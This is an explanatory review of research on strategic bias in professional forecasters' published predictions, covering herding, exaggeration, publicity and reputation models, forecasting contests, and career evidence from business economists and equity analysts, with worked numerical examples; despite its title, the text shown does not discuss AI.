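# Strategic bias in professional forecasters' published predictions: the evidence, and what it implies for public estimates of AI catastrophe

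## What published forecasts are and how they can depart from belief

Professional forecasters include business economists, who forecast growth, inflation and interest rates, and equity analysts, who forecast company earnings and recommend which shares to buy. Firms, investors and governments use their published forecasts to plan, and researchers use them as a record of what informed people expected at the time. Both uses rest on the assumption that forecasters publish what they believe. Research in economics and finance, most of it from the 1990s onward, questions this assumption. Forecasters may serve their employers, clients or reputations better by publishing a number other than the one they expect. When they do so for that reason, the difference between the published forecast and their belief is called strategic bias.

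### The two professions and their pay

Business economists work for banks, securities firms, industrial companies and consultancies. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, divide the job into two roles. Inside the firm, the economist tracks the economy and advises managers, who plan badly if the forecast is wrong. Outside it, the economist markets the firm through speeches, television interviews and press quotations that keep its name in front of clients. The balance between the roles varies, since an industrial company mostly wants a forecast it can use for planning, whereas independent consultants have to market themselves. Owen Lamont, a finance economist who had worked for a forecasting firm, said in The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), "What they get paid for is their reputation",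 by which he meant whether they improve the firm's image or bring in clients.

Firms use accuracy rankings to market their forecasts. *Business Week* used to publish a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast for the past year had come closest, and the publisher of the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* honoured its winner at an annual dinner. As Laster and colleagues point out, the press has little reason to name the worst forecaster, because firms supply their forecasts for free and could stop. A forecaster therefore gets publicity for a very good year, while a bad year usually goes unmentioned. When Laurence Meyer was nominated to the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the top Blue Chip forecast. Employers still advertise such results. RSM (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, announced that its two economists had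 come fifth among several hundred in Bloomberg's accuracy ranking for the first quarter of 2026. Firms can also use their distance from other forecasters as a selling point. Semafor's *Analysts paint bright picture for US economy in 2026* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the chief US economist of Goldman Sachs presented the bank's firmest views as an "above-consensus" growth forecast and a "below-consensus" inflation forecast.

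Most research on equity analysts covers "sell-side" analysts, who work for brokerages and investment banks. Each follows a list of companies, forecasts their earnings per share and tells clients whether to buy, hold or sell. Fund managers are the main readers, and they pay for the research largely through the trading business they give the analyst's employer. Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell‐Side Analyst Compensation at High‐Status Investment Banks?*, used a major investment bank's confidential records to study analysts' pay. They found that pay rose with "All-Star" status, contributions to investment banking, the size of the portfolio covered and recognition as a top stock picker in the *Wall Street Journal*. They found no evidence that it rose with the accuracy of earnings forecasts, though accuracy was related to which analysts left their jobs. These records cover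 only one bank, but Temple University's Fox School of Business reports a similar finding from a survey of analysts, with 18 follow-up interviews, that its professor Lawrence Brown conducted with colleagues elsewhere. Accurate forecasts and profitable recommendations had relatively little direct effect on the pay of the analysts surveyed.

Unlike most business economists, analysts also face pressure to write favorably about the companies they cover. A company may be a client of the investment bankers at the analyst's firm, in which case researchers call the analyst "affiliated". It may also be a source of information that the analyst would lose by writing an unfriendly report.

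### Where the numbers come from

Most of the evidence on economists comes from four surveys, three of which print names. *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* is a monthly newsletter that lists the forecasts of several dozen named firms. *Business Week* published forecasts for the coming year in its year-end issue; Lamont's sample, from 1971 to 1992, covered 118 economists and 15 econometric models. The *Wall Street Journal* has surveyed economists since 1981, at first twice a year and now quarterly. Its panel grew from twelve economists in January 1982 to fifty-five in July 2002, all identified by name and employer (Mitchell and Pearce 2004, *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*).

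The fourth is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started in 1968 and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over in 1990. The bank releases every individual forecast under a code number, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* allow no exceptions to anonymity. The bank's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) thanks many of its 32 respondents by name but does not link them to their forecasts. Several of their employers, including Visa, Wells Fargo and Eaton, have also forecast under their own names in Blue Chip. In the survey's early decades, a single code number could stand for different people, according to the bank's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers*.

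The standard source for equity analysts' forecasts is I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, a commercial database. It records each analyst's earnings forecasts and recommendations, so researchers can follow one person across companies, years and employers. Analysts issue these forecasts to clients under their own and their brokerage's names, so the forecasts are attributed, like the Blue Chip, *Business Week* and *Wall Street Journal* figures.

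### Error, consensus and distance from it

A forecast error is the difference between the published number and the outcome. The sign convention varies: in Mitchell and Pearce, a positive error means the forecast was too low, while in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, a handbook survey of the field by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), it means the forecast was too high. Squaring the error removes the sign and gives large misses more weight, so a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one. The consensus forecast is the average of all forecasts of the same quantity published at about the same time.

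How far a forecast is from the consensus depends on when it is made. In Wolters Kluwer's *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* (2023), the consensus forecast for US growth in 2023 rose from 0.5 percent in January to 2.0 percent in August, when individual forecasts ranged from 1.3 (Barclays) to 2.3 (three firms). A forecast of 2.0 percent would have been far above the consensus in January but matched it by August.

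Suppose the consensus forecast for next year's growth is 2.0 percent and fairly reflects public information. One economist has a model that predicts 3.2 percent. She knows that her model errs and that public information is worth something, so she weights the two equally and arrives at 2.6 percent. That is her honest forecast, the number she believes given everything she knows. The technical term is her conditional expectation, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. As Marinovic and colleagues stress, an honest forecast normally lies between the public view and the forecaster's private information, so some pull toward the consensus is good practice.

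If she publishes 2.2, she is herding, which means publishing a number closer to the consensus than her honest forecast. If she publishes 3.2, she is exaggerating, or "anti-herding", because she is publishing her model's figure as though public information were worthless. The 3.2 is also a bold forecast, meaning one far from the consensus, but a colleague who sincerely expects 3.2 can publish the same bold forecast without exaggerating. Similarly, an economist who publishes 2.0 because she expects 2.0 is not herding. Anyone with the newsletter can measure boldness, but measuring herding or exaggeration requires the honest forecast, which nobody prints. Some studies have tried to infer herding from a narrow spread of forecasts, but Marinovic and colleagues object that forecasters with little private information will honestly publish similar numbers.

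How much accuracy does misreporting cost? Write x for the outcome, m for the honest forecast and f for the published one. The expected squared error is then

E[(x − f)²] = Var(x) + (m − f)²

where Var(x) is the forecaster's unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome. If growth typically strays about one point from her honest forecast, so that Var(x) is 1, publishing 2.6 gives an expected squared error of 1.00. Publishing 2.2 raises it to 1.16 and publishing 3.2 to 1.36. A departure of only a tenth of a point raises it to 1.01. Small distortions are nearly free, and so a modest reward for standing close to the crowd, or away from it, can be enough to move the published number.

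### Distortions that cancel and leans that do not

A second economist has private information that is as pessimistic as the first one's is optimistic, and an honest forecast of 1.4. The table shows what the two publish under different types of misreporting.

| | First economist | Second economist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Both herd | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Both exaggerate | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
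| Both add half a point | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The direction in which herding or exaggeration shifts a forecast depends on the forecaster's own information, so these distortions change the spread of forecasts but not their average. A shared bias in one direction, such as the optimism of analysts who want a company's business, makes the average wrong while the spread still looks normal. A panel can therefore pass a test for zero average error even if nobody on it reports honestly, and collecting more forecasts does not reduce a shared bias.

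These distortions cancel only when forecasters' private information points in both directions. Suppose instead that almost everyone has seen signs of a boom, so honest forecasts cluster around 2.6 while last month's consensus was 2.0. If they all herd toward the old figure and publish 2.2, the new average understates what the panel believes by 0.4. Such errors go in both directions and average out over many years, but they need not cancel in any single year.

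### Three explanations for a forecast that looks biased

Researchers can seldom tell from real forecasts which of these processes produced them. Marinovic and colleagues assembled 1,318 forecasts of US growth published in *Business Week* from 1972 to 2004. The forecasts averaged 2.7 percent, half a percentage point below average actual growth of 3.2 percent. This pessimism could be strategic, if clients or employers rewarded economists for sounding cautious.

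Asymmetric loss could also explain an average lean in the forecasts. When an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other, a sensible forecaster shifts her forecast to make the more harmful error less likely. An economist whose firm would suffer more from an unforeseen recession than from an unforeseen boom might publish a figure below her expectation with no wish to mislead anybody. A third possibility is honest error, in which the economists believed their numbers and were wrong, whether through overconfidence, poor models or bad luck. Luck is a serious possibility here because forecasters tend to err in the same direction at the same time, so 1,318 errors spread over 33 years carry little more information about an average lean than 33 errors would. The size of the errors also depends on which growth figures the forecasts are compared with. Marinovic and colleagues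 used the latest revised figures, while Laster and colleagues prefer the first official release, and forecasters can hardly be blamed for later revisions.

The same three-way ambiguity applies to forecasts that look exaggerated. Laster and colleagues attribute outlying growth forecasts to the pursuit of publicity, but they call their evidence indirect and acknowledge a psychological explanation, that forecasters give the consensus too little weight because they overrate their own judgement. Marinovic and colleagues also favour a strategic explanation but concede that overconfidence would fit their data. Even a bias that matches the forecaster's interests may not be deliberate. Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts were biased toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. According to Laster and colleagues, he left open whether this was deliberate or unconscious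 wishful thinking.

Strategic bias and asymmetric loss are not cleanly separate. Marinovic and colleagues remark that their model of strategic forecasters can serve as a foundation for asymmetric loss functions, since a forecaster whose reputation suffers more from one kind of miss does face asymmetric losses. In practice, the distinction depends on whose losses they are, so a lean in a forecast is strategic bias rather than prudence when it protects the forecaster at the user's expense instead of protecting the user.

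It is hard to tell whether a published forecast departs from what the forecaster believes, because beliefs cannot be observed directly. Mitchell and Pearce note that this is why surveys attract economists, but that many economists doubt whether surveys capture people's expectations. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, gives a reason for the doubt: forecasters may use their published numbers to manage what others think of their ability. A single outcome is weak evidence of what a forecaster believed. In the example above, the exaggerated 3.2 is more accurate than the honest 2.6 whenever growth exceeds 2.9, and if her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, that happens about 38 percent of the time. A long record is more informative because it can show that a forecaster habitually gives private information too much weight, but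 it may not show why, since a publicity seeker and a sincerely overconfident economist could leave identical records.

Researchers have therefore looked for cases where incentives differ but beliefs apparently do not. They compare forecasters with and without a conflict of interest, named and anonymous surveys, and forecasts made before and after a rule changed for unrelated reasons. Each comparison is reliable only to the extent that the beliefs really are similar. If economists who start their own consultancies make bolder forecasts than those at banks, they may be courting publicity, or unusually confident people may be more likely to start consultancies.

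## What theory predicts when forecasters are paid for reputation, publicity or influence

If independent consultants publish bolder forecasts than bank economists, strategy can explain the gap only if the consultants' incentives favour boldness, which depends on what they are rewarded for. An economist who wants clients to think she is well informed may gain by staying close to the consensus, while one competing for an accuracy prize may gain by moving away from it. One whose employer profits when the economy looks strong has a reason to publish a high forecast whatever her rivals do.

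### Public and private information

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model forecasters who share some information and also have some of their own. The public information points to an outcome of µ and has precision ν. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher ν means less uncertainty. Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals the outcome x plus a random error and has precision τ. The signal need not be secret data, since it can come from the forecaster's own way of interpreting figures that everyone has. The honest forecast weights the two sources by their precision:

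m = (νµ + τs) / (ν + τ)

For the economist in the earlier example, µ is 2.0, s is 3.2 and both precisions are 1, so the honest weight on her signal is 0.50 and her honest forecast is 2.6. These precisions mean that growth typically differs from the public view by about one point, and that her signal typically differs from growth by about the same amount.

Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes because forecasters always give some weight to the shared prior mean, µ. When growth is well above µ, most honest forecasts will have been too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often takes this pattern for herding, although it would appear even if nobody herded.

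### Why a good reputation pulls forecasts toward the public view

Forecasters whom clients and employers consider well informed earn more and have better careers. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this does not reward honesty, even though the honest forecast has the smallest expected error, because clients who want to judge a forecaster's talent infer the private signal behind her forecast. Since anyone can get the public information, they remove its influence from the forecast and compare what remains with the outcome.

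Suppose clients believe that the economist reports honestly, and she publishes 2.6. They know that µ is 2.0 and that she gives her signal half the weight, so they can work backwards:

s = [(τ + ν)f − νµ] / τ = 3.2

When the growth figure arrives, clients will compare it with her signal of 3.2. She expects growth of 2.6, so she expects her signal to look 0.6 too high. She would look better informed if clients thought her signal had been 2.6, the outcome she considers most likely. She therefore publishes 2.3, as an honest forecaster with a signal of 2.6 would. The weight on her signal falls from τ/(τ + ν) to the square of that fraction, here from 0.50 to 0.25. This is herding in the strict sense, even though she has not looked at any other forecaster's prediction.

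Clients who understand how she shades her forecast will correct for it. If they expect a weight of 0.25, they read a forecast of 2.3 as a signal of 3.2, and she has a reason to shade her forecast again. The same happens under any rule that lets clients recover her exact signal. So in equilibrium, where clients read forecasts correctly and no forecaster gains by changing hers, clients cannot learn everything forecasters know from the published numbers.

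In one equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen work out, forecasters can still credibly report whether their signal lies above or below µ, but nothing more. With both precisions at 1, they publish either 2.56 or 1.44, so an economist with a signal of 3.2 and a colleague with a signal of 2.1 both publish 2.56. These forecasts are correct on average but carry less information than honest ones. Concern for reputation therefore raises the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.68, compared with 1.00 for someone who knows only the public view. Herding of the 2.3 kind persists only if clients take forecasts at face value, or if forecasters have other reasons to care about accuracy.

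The result also depends on how clients judge forecasters. If clients could commit in advance to looking only at the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters would do best to report honestly. If clients never learned the outcome, Marinovic and colleagues argue, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would repeat the public view to hide the noise in her own information.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, had earlier described a different kind of reputational herding, in which managers invest one after another and a later manager may copy an earlier one while ignoring good information of his own. The argument assumes that able managers tend to see the same thing, while poor ones see unrelated noise. Agreeing with a predecessor therefore suggests that both managers are able, while disagreeing suggests that one of them is poor. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000),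 in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that, except in degenerate cases, the same model produces herding even when able managers' information is not correlated in this way.

The two accounts predict different patterns in published forecasts. Copying requires an earlier forecast, and forecasters can cluster around whichever number came first, even if it is far from the public view. A copied forecast adds no new information. The pull that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe affects even a forecaster who publishes at the same time as everyone else, and her forecast still reveals some of her private information.

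### Why a contest pushes forecasts away from it

Ottaviani and Sørensen model an extreme version of the accuracy rankings, in which a large number of forecasters publish simultaneously and those closest to the outcome share a prize. A forecaster who publishes c can expect a payoff proportional to

(chance that the outcome is c) / (number of rivals who also publish c when the outcome is c)

The chance on the top line peaks at her honest forecast of 2.6, and the curve is nearly flat there, so moving to 2.7 barely lowers that chance. Her rivals all give some weight to the public view, so the number of correct forecasts is highest when growth turns out to be 2.0 and falls steadily with distance from it. If she moves her forecast further from 2.0, she shares the prize with fewer people when she wins, and at first this gain exceeds the loss from her lower chance of winning.

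If all her rivals reported honestly, her best reply would be to publish her raw signal, 3.2. But they have the same incentive, and as they spread out, the centre becomes less crowded and there is less to gain from leaving it. The process settles where everyone gives the private signal a weight of

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

With both precisions at 1, this is 0.618, and she publishes 2.74. The exaggeration is modest because everyone else exaggerates too. If everyone else were honest and public information were more than about 1.6 times as precise as private signals, their forecasts would bunch so tightly that a lone strategist could always gain by going further out, and so would have no best forecast.

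The table compares the cases with each precision set to 1. The last two columns follow from the model's assumptions, including that forecasters' private errors are independent.

| | Weight on private signal | Her forecast | Expected squared error of one forecast | Expected squared error of the average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Reputation, with trusting clients | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
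| Contest | 0.618 | 2.74 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Contest forecasts are individually worse than honest ones, but their average is better. Averaging honest forecasts counts the public view once per forecaster, although it is only one piece of information, so the average stays too close to µ. Exaggeration partly corrects this. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, credit Lichtendahl and co-authors with proving this advantage in 2013, but add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging and can use honest reports. In practice, errors that forecasters share shrink the advantage.

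Each incentive distorts forecasts only when forecasters and their audience share public information. Without it, ν is zero and the honest forecast is the private signal. Clients then have no public information to remove from the forecast, so the economist cannot improve her image by shading it, and rivals have no common starting point to crowd around.

Real forecasters usually want both a good reputation and a high ranking. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two rewards and write θ for the strength of the reputational concern relative to the competitive one. The weight on the private signal becomes

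α(θ) = (√(τ(4ν + τ) − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ) / 2ν

With both precisions at 1, the weight is 0.618 when θ is 0 and falls to the honest 0.50 when θ is 0.25. As θ approaches 1, the weight falls to zero and the forecast adds nothing to the public view. Past that point, forecasters can convey only coarse information, such as "high" or "low". Forecasts are therefore honest at only one mixture of the two rewards. A record that looks honest does not prove that the forecaster had no incentive to distort, since two opposing incentives may have cancelled out.

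A reader who knew µ, both precisions and θ could work back to the honest forecast from any number on this scale outside the coarse range, but few readers know all four.

### Publicity without private information

Laster and colleagues explain bold forecasts without assuming that anyone has private information. In their model, every forecaster agrees on the probability f(x) of each possible outcome x and knows how many others are publishing each number. Employers pay for accuracy, with a penalty proportional to the squared error, and for publicity. A correct forecast brings publicity worth P, which the firm shares with every other firm that published the same number.

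Where employers pay only for accuracy, everybody publishes the mean. Where they pay only for publicity, a forecaster looks for the outcome with the highest ratio of f(x) to n(x), the number of people publishing it. If one outcome offers a better ratio than another, forecasters move to it until the advantage disappears. With N forecasters, the result is

n(x) = N·f(x)

Suppose 100 forecasters are predicting a variable that can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points from its mean, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If P, the publicity shared equally by those who are right, is 100 units, then 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 forecasters choose the respective values. Each of the 40 in the centre has a 40 percent chance of 2.5 units, while each of the 10 at either end has a 10 percent chance of 10 units. Every forecaster expects 1 unit, so nobody gains by changing their forecast.

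When employers pay for accuracy as well, the numbers become

n(x) = P·f(x) / (k + r·x²)

where r is the weight on accuracy relative to publicity, and k takes whatever value makes the forecasters add up to N. In the same example with r at 0.82, k is about 0.60. About 67 forecasters now choose the centre, 14 choose each of −1 and 1, and between two and three choose each end. A forecaster at either end expects 3.88 units of publicity and gives up 3.28 in accuracy pay, which leaves the same 0.60 that the people in the centre expect.

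All hundred forecasters in this example hold the same beliefs, but a newsletter that printed their forecasts would seem to show a wide range of opinion. A careful reader can learn from a bold forecast in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest because it comes from a forecaster with an unusual signal, whereas in the publicity model it shows only that the forecaster found a value with little competition. The two models agree when private signals become worthless, since Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the forecasts in their contest then also spread out in line with the probabilities of the outcomes.

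The more an employer values publicity over accuracy, the further its forecasters should be from the mean. Laster and colleagues tested this prediction with data on different industries. The consensus can still be right, because if high and low outcomes are equally likely, forecasters spread evenly on both sides of the mean. If too many forecast high, low forecasts become more profitable until the balance returns.

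When employers pay for both accuracy and publicity, this depends on the distribution of outcomes being symmetric. Suppose growth can fall three points below its mean with probability 0.1, match it with probability 0.6, or exceed it by one point with probability 0.3. With 100 forecasters, P at 100 and r at 0.5, only about two forecast the slump, while 23 forecast the mild boom, and the consensus is 0.17 points too high. The slump is so far from the mean that the accuracy penalty deters most forecasters from predicting it, even though a correct call would bring a lot of publicity. If publicity is the only reward, the bias disappears, because n(x) is then proportional to the probability of x, whatever the shape of the distribution.

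### Career stage

The prediction that reputation pulls forecasts toward µ depends on the forecaster knowing no more about her own ability than her clients do. If she knows that her signals are precise and updates honestly, she moves further from the public view than a less able colleague would. Distance from µ is then a sign of talent, so forecasters have a reason to exaggerate it. According to Marinovic and colleagues, this effect is strong when public information is precise and almost absent when the outcome is very uncertain.

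Forecasters learn about their own ability over a career, so the direction of the bias may change with age. Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier argued in *Herding Over the Career* (1999) that young managers, who know little about their own ability, should be conservative, while older managers, who know more, should exaggerate. The mixed model gives another reason to expect this pattern, because older forecasters have less reputation left to build, which lowers θ and increases the weight on the private signal.

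Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, predict the opposite. In their model, a manager makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to appear to learn quickly. Early on, he exaggerates his own information, since a fast learner would react strongly to what he sees. Later he becomes too conservative and does not change his investments when new information arrives, because a large change would suggest that his earlier judgement was poor.

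The two theories make conflicting predictions from different assumptions. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that Prendergast and Stole's manager keeps making visible decisions about the same unchanging quantity, and that the people judging him never see its true value. Annual growth forecasts concern a new quantity each year, and the statistics office publishes the result, so in that respect Avery and Chevalier's argument fits them better. Someone who has spent years publishing estimates of a single long-run quantity is closer to Prendergast and Stole's manager. A finding that older forecasters are bolder would support Avery and Chevalier's theory over Prendergast and Stole's, though confidence that grows with age could also explain it.

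### Forecasts meant to influence the audience

Reputation and contest incentives don't change the average forecast as long as private signals point up as often as down. The average does shift under a partisan incentive, which rewards a forecaster for moving her audience in one direction. Marinovic and colleagues add such an incentive to their model by having clients reward a forecaster most when the signal she appears to have is a fixed amount β above the outcome. A positive β raises all forecasts, and a larger β raises them more.

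A simpler version shows what determines the size of the shift. Suppose a forecaster gains b for every point by which she raises her forecast f above the honest m, and loses c times the square of that distance in accuracy. She maximizes

b(f − m) − c(f − m)²

and therefore publishes f = m + b/2c. If b equals c, she adds half a point. Neither µ nor her signal appears in the added term, so every forecaster with the same incentive adds the same amount.

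Readers who know about the incentive can subtract the half point. The forecaster will still add it, because readers who expect it would take an honest number as a sign of pessimism. The forecast misleads readers when they do not know whether the forecaster has such an incentive or how strong it is. Marinovic and colleagues give the examples of managers forecasting their own company's earnings, incumbent politicians who benefit from a bright economic outlook, and analysts whose employers want investment-banking business. The same logic applies to an economist who hopes to sway a referendum.

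### When the forecast is a probability

Some forecasts give the probability of an event, such as a recession, instead of a quantity. Forecasting tournaments often grade these forecasts with the quadratic score, 1 − (y − x)², where y is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who is paid her score maximizes her expected payment by stating the probability she believes. As with quantities, small departures from that belief make little difference. If she believes the probability is 0.60 but states 0.61, her expected score falls by only 0.0001.

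Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. If you and your rival both believe an event has a probability of 0.60 and both report that, you tie, which amounts to an even chance of winning. If you report 0.61 instead, you win outright whenever the event happens, so by your own estimate your chance of winning rises to 60 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

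Your rival can respond with 0.62. If only winning matters, you both end up stating 1, even though you both believe 0.60. Neither of you gains by retreating to 0.99, because that wins only if the event doesn't happen, which you both think has a 40 percent chance. For an event that you both consider unlikely, the same competition pushes both statements toward 0. Forecasters who are also paid for their score have a reason to stop short of certainty, but Lichtendahl and Winkler find that they typically still exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters, whose beliefs match how often events occur, can then look overconfident, though a reader who knows about the competition can correct for it.

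This changes the earlier conclusion about averages. Forecasters who exaggerate a quantity move away from µ in both directions, but two rivals with the same belief about a yes-or-no event both move toward the same end of the scale, and so does their average. In a large field, crowding spreads forecasters out again, as it did the publicity seekers. If 100 forecasters who all believe 0.60 compete for one shared prize, they have no reason to move once 60 of them state 1 and 40 state 0. The average is then 0.60 again, although none of them has stated that belief.

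Rivals with different beliefs have a similar incentive to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so she gives herself a 0.2 chance of winning. If she instead states anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance to 0.8. To choose well, she needs to know roughly what her rival will state, and some contestants try to find out. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball results, modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

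Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks a winner from the forecasts and outcomes without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with her score relative to the average score of the others. Because that chance depends on her forecast in the same way her score does, she maximizes it by stating what she believes.

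Asking more questions does not necessarily remove the incentive to misreport in a forecasting contest, although organizers have often hoped it would, since luck should matter less over a long series. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and her rivals know nothing and state 0.5 each time. If the true probabilities are all 0.9 or 0.1 and there are at least 32 events, the expert is more likely to win by stating 0.7 or 0.3 than by staying close to her beliefs, provided the others report honestly. This lowers her expected score but also makes it less variable, which protects her lead. Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive and can gain from extreme forecasts that make their scores more variable.

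Strong and weak contestants may therefore misreport in opposite directions on the same questions. Monroe and colleagues find, however, that two contestants report close to their beliefs if each thinks she has a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure of both the outcomes and her opponent's reports. They expect this to hold in contests with a moderate number of questions, such as geopolitical tournaments, because a very long series would reveal who is better and leave the weaker contestant without a chance.

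## Career stage and boldness among economists and equity analysts

Avery and Chevalier's theory implies that forecasters grow bolder as their careers advance, while Prendergast and Stole's implies that they grow more cautious. In 1995, before either theory was published, Lamont tested how business economists' boldness changes with experience. He assumed that a forecaster's reward depends on how far her forecast is from the outcome and from the average of other forecasts. A bigger error always lowers the reward. Distance from the average may raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the effect may depend on how established she is. He argued that if the reward depended only on accuracy, experience would not affect how far her forecasts are from the average.

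### Lamont's test on business economists

Lamont used the *Business Week* forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. Mitchell and Pearce, who later applied his method to the *Wall Street Journal* panel, set out an equation of this form:

|f − c| = β₀ + β₁·AGE + β₂·AGE·MODEL + β₃·SPREAD + β₄·OWN

Here f is one forecaster's number and c is the average of all the others. AGE starts at 1 in the year a forecaster first appears in the survey and rises by one each year, so an economist who joined after twenty years in the profession counts as a newcomer. SPREAD is the average disagreement among the other forecasters, which controls for uncertain years, when everybody's forecasts lie further apart. OWN marks economists whose firms bear their names, and the MODEL term lets the effect of experience differ for forecasts made with econometric models.

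Lamont found that forecasters moved further from the consensus as they gained experience. Their forecasts of growth in gross national product moved 0.22 percentage points further away for every ten years of experience, according to The University of Chicago Magazine, when growth itself was often only 2 or 3 percent. *マクロ経済予測の予測形成におけるPublicity効果* (Komaki and Yajima, 2009), a Japanese study of the "publicity effect" in economic forecasts, gives the range of Lamont's estimates as 0.14 to 0.35 points per decade. Lamont found no significant effect for the econometric models. This is a useful check, because any general widening of disagreement that SPREAD missed should have appeared in the models' forecasts too.

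Most of the change came from the 11 economists who founded firms under their own names during the period and became much bolder. Those who stayed with one employer hardly changed over their careers. Lamont's explanation to the magazine was that owners want publicity more than employees do, and "by making radical forecasts, you get more publicity".

Accuracy also got worse with experience. A shift of 0.22 points would hardly cause this by itself. In the earlier example, moving that far from her honest forecast would raise a forecaster's expected squared error only from 1.00 to about 1.05. A loss of accuracy that shows up in 22 years of data suggests that a smaller group of forecasters made larger shifts. This fits Mitchell and Pearce's report that the loss disappears from Lamont's results once he accounts for economists who run their own firms. Lamont's results are therefore better evidence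 about owning a firm than about growing older.

### Analysts who lose their jobs

Unlike economists who own their firms, equity analysts can be dismissed by an employer, so their job losses give more direct evidence of career incentives. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that employers were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate earnings forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, employers were also more likely to dismiss the inexperienced ones for bold forecasts.

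The first result can be explained without a theory of herding. An employer who has watched an analyst for ten years learns little from one more bad forecast, but a newcomer's bad forecast is a large part of what the employer knows about them. The penalty for boldness is harder to explain this way, because the comparison already controls for accuracy. It makes sense if employers treat agreement with other analysts as a sign of competence, as they do in Scharfstein and Stein's theory.

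Inexperienced analysts behaved as though they knew about the penalty. According to Komaki and Yajima's summary of the findings, these analysts issued forecasts late and kept them close to the existing consensus. An analyst who waits can see what her rivals have published, so the delay fits copying better than it fits the bias toward public information that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe.

*Measuring the Career Concerns of Security Analysts* (Kubik and Hong, 2000) found that analysts with poor records who kept their jobs were more likely to lose coverage of companies with a high market value or a large following among analysts. The penalties of dismissal and lost coverage were both stronger at high-status brokerages. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that optimism helped analysts' careers even at equal accuracy, so employers may also treat high and low forecasts differently.

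Researchers studying analysts' careers often have to infer a bad outcome when an analyst disappears from the I/B/E/S database, but some of these analysts have taken better jobs with fund managers. If funds tend to hire talented young analysts who make bold calls, these analysts' departures will look like punishment for boldness.

### Why boldness goes with accuracy in one profession and error in the other

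Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, call a forecast bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. They call all other forecasts "herding". Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $2.00 per share and an analyst's last forecast was $1.90. A new forecast of $2.10 would be bold, while $1.96 would count as herding because it moves toward the consensus. Because the label describes the direction of a revision, an analyst who goes from $1.50 to $1.60 also counts as herding, although she remains 40 cents below the consensus and may sincerely expect $1.60.

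Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, had been more accurate in the past and worked for larger brokerages. They were less likely to if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than herding ones, the opposite of what Lamont found among economists. Herding revisions were more strongly associated with the error that remained afterwards than bold ones were. If an analyst has used everything she knows, the size of her latest revision should not help predict her error, so this suggests that herding revisions left information out.

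In the model from the previous section, bolder forecasts can be either more or less accurate. The table assumes that public information has a precision of 1 in every row, and that the private signal has a precision of 1 in every row but the last. Distances are averages, assuming bell-shaped errors.

| | Weight on private signal | Average distance from public view | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
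| Herding | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerating or overconfident | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Honest, with a signal three times as precise | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Forecasters who stop herding become bolder and more accurate, as do honest forecasters whose information improves, but those who start to exaggerate become bolder and less accurate. Clement and Tse's results therefore suggest that bold earnings forecasts contain private information that more cautious forecasters underuse, while Lamont's suggest that bold growth forecasts contain little information to justify their distance from the consensus.

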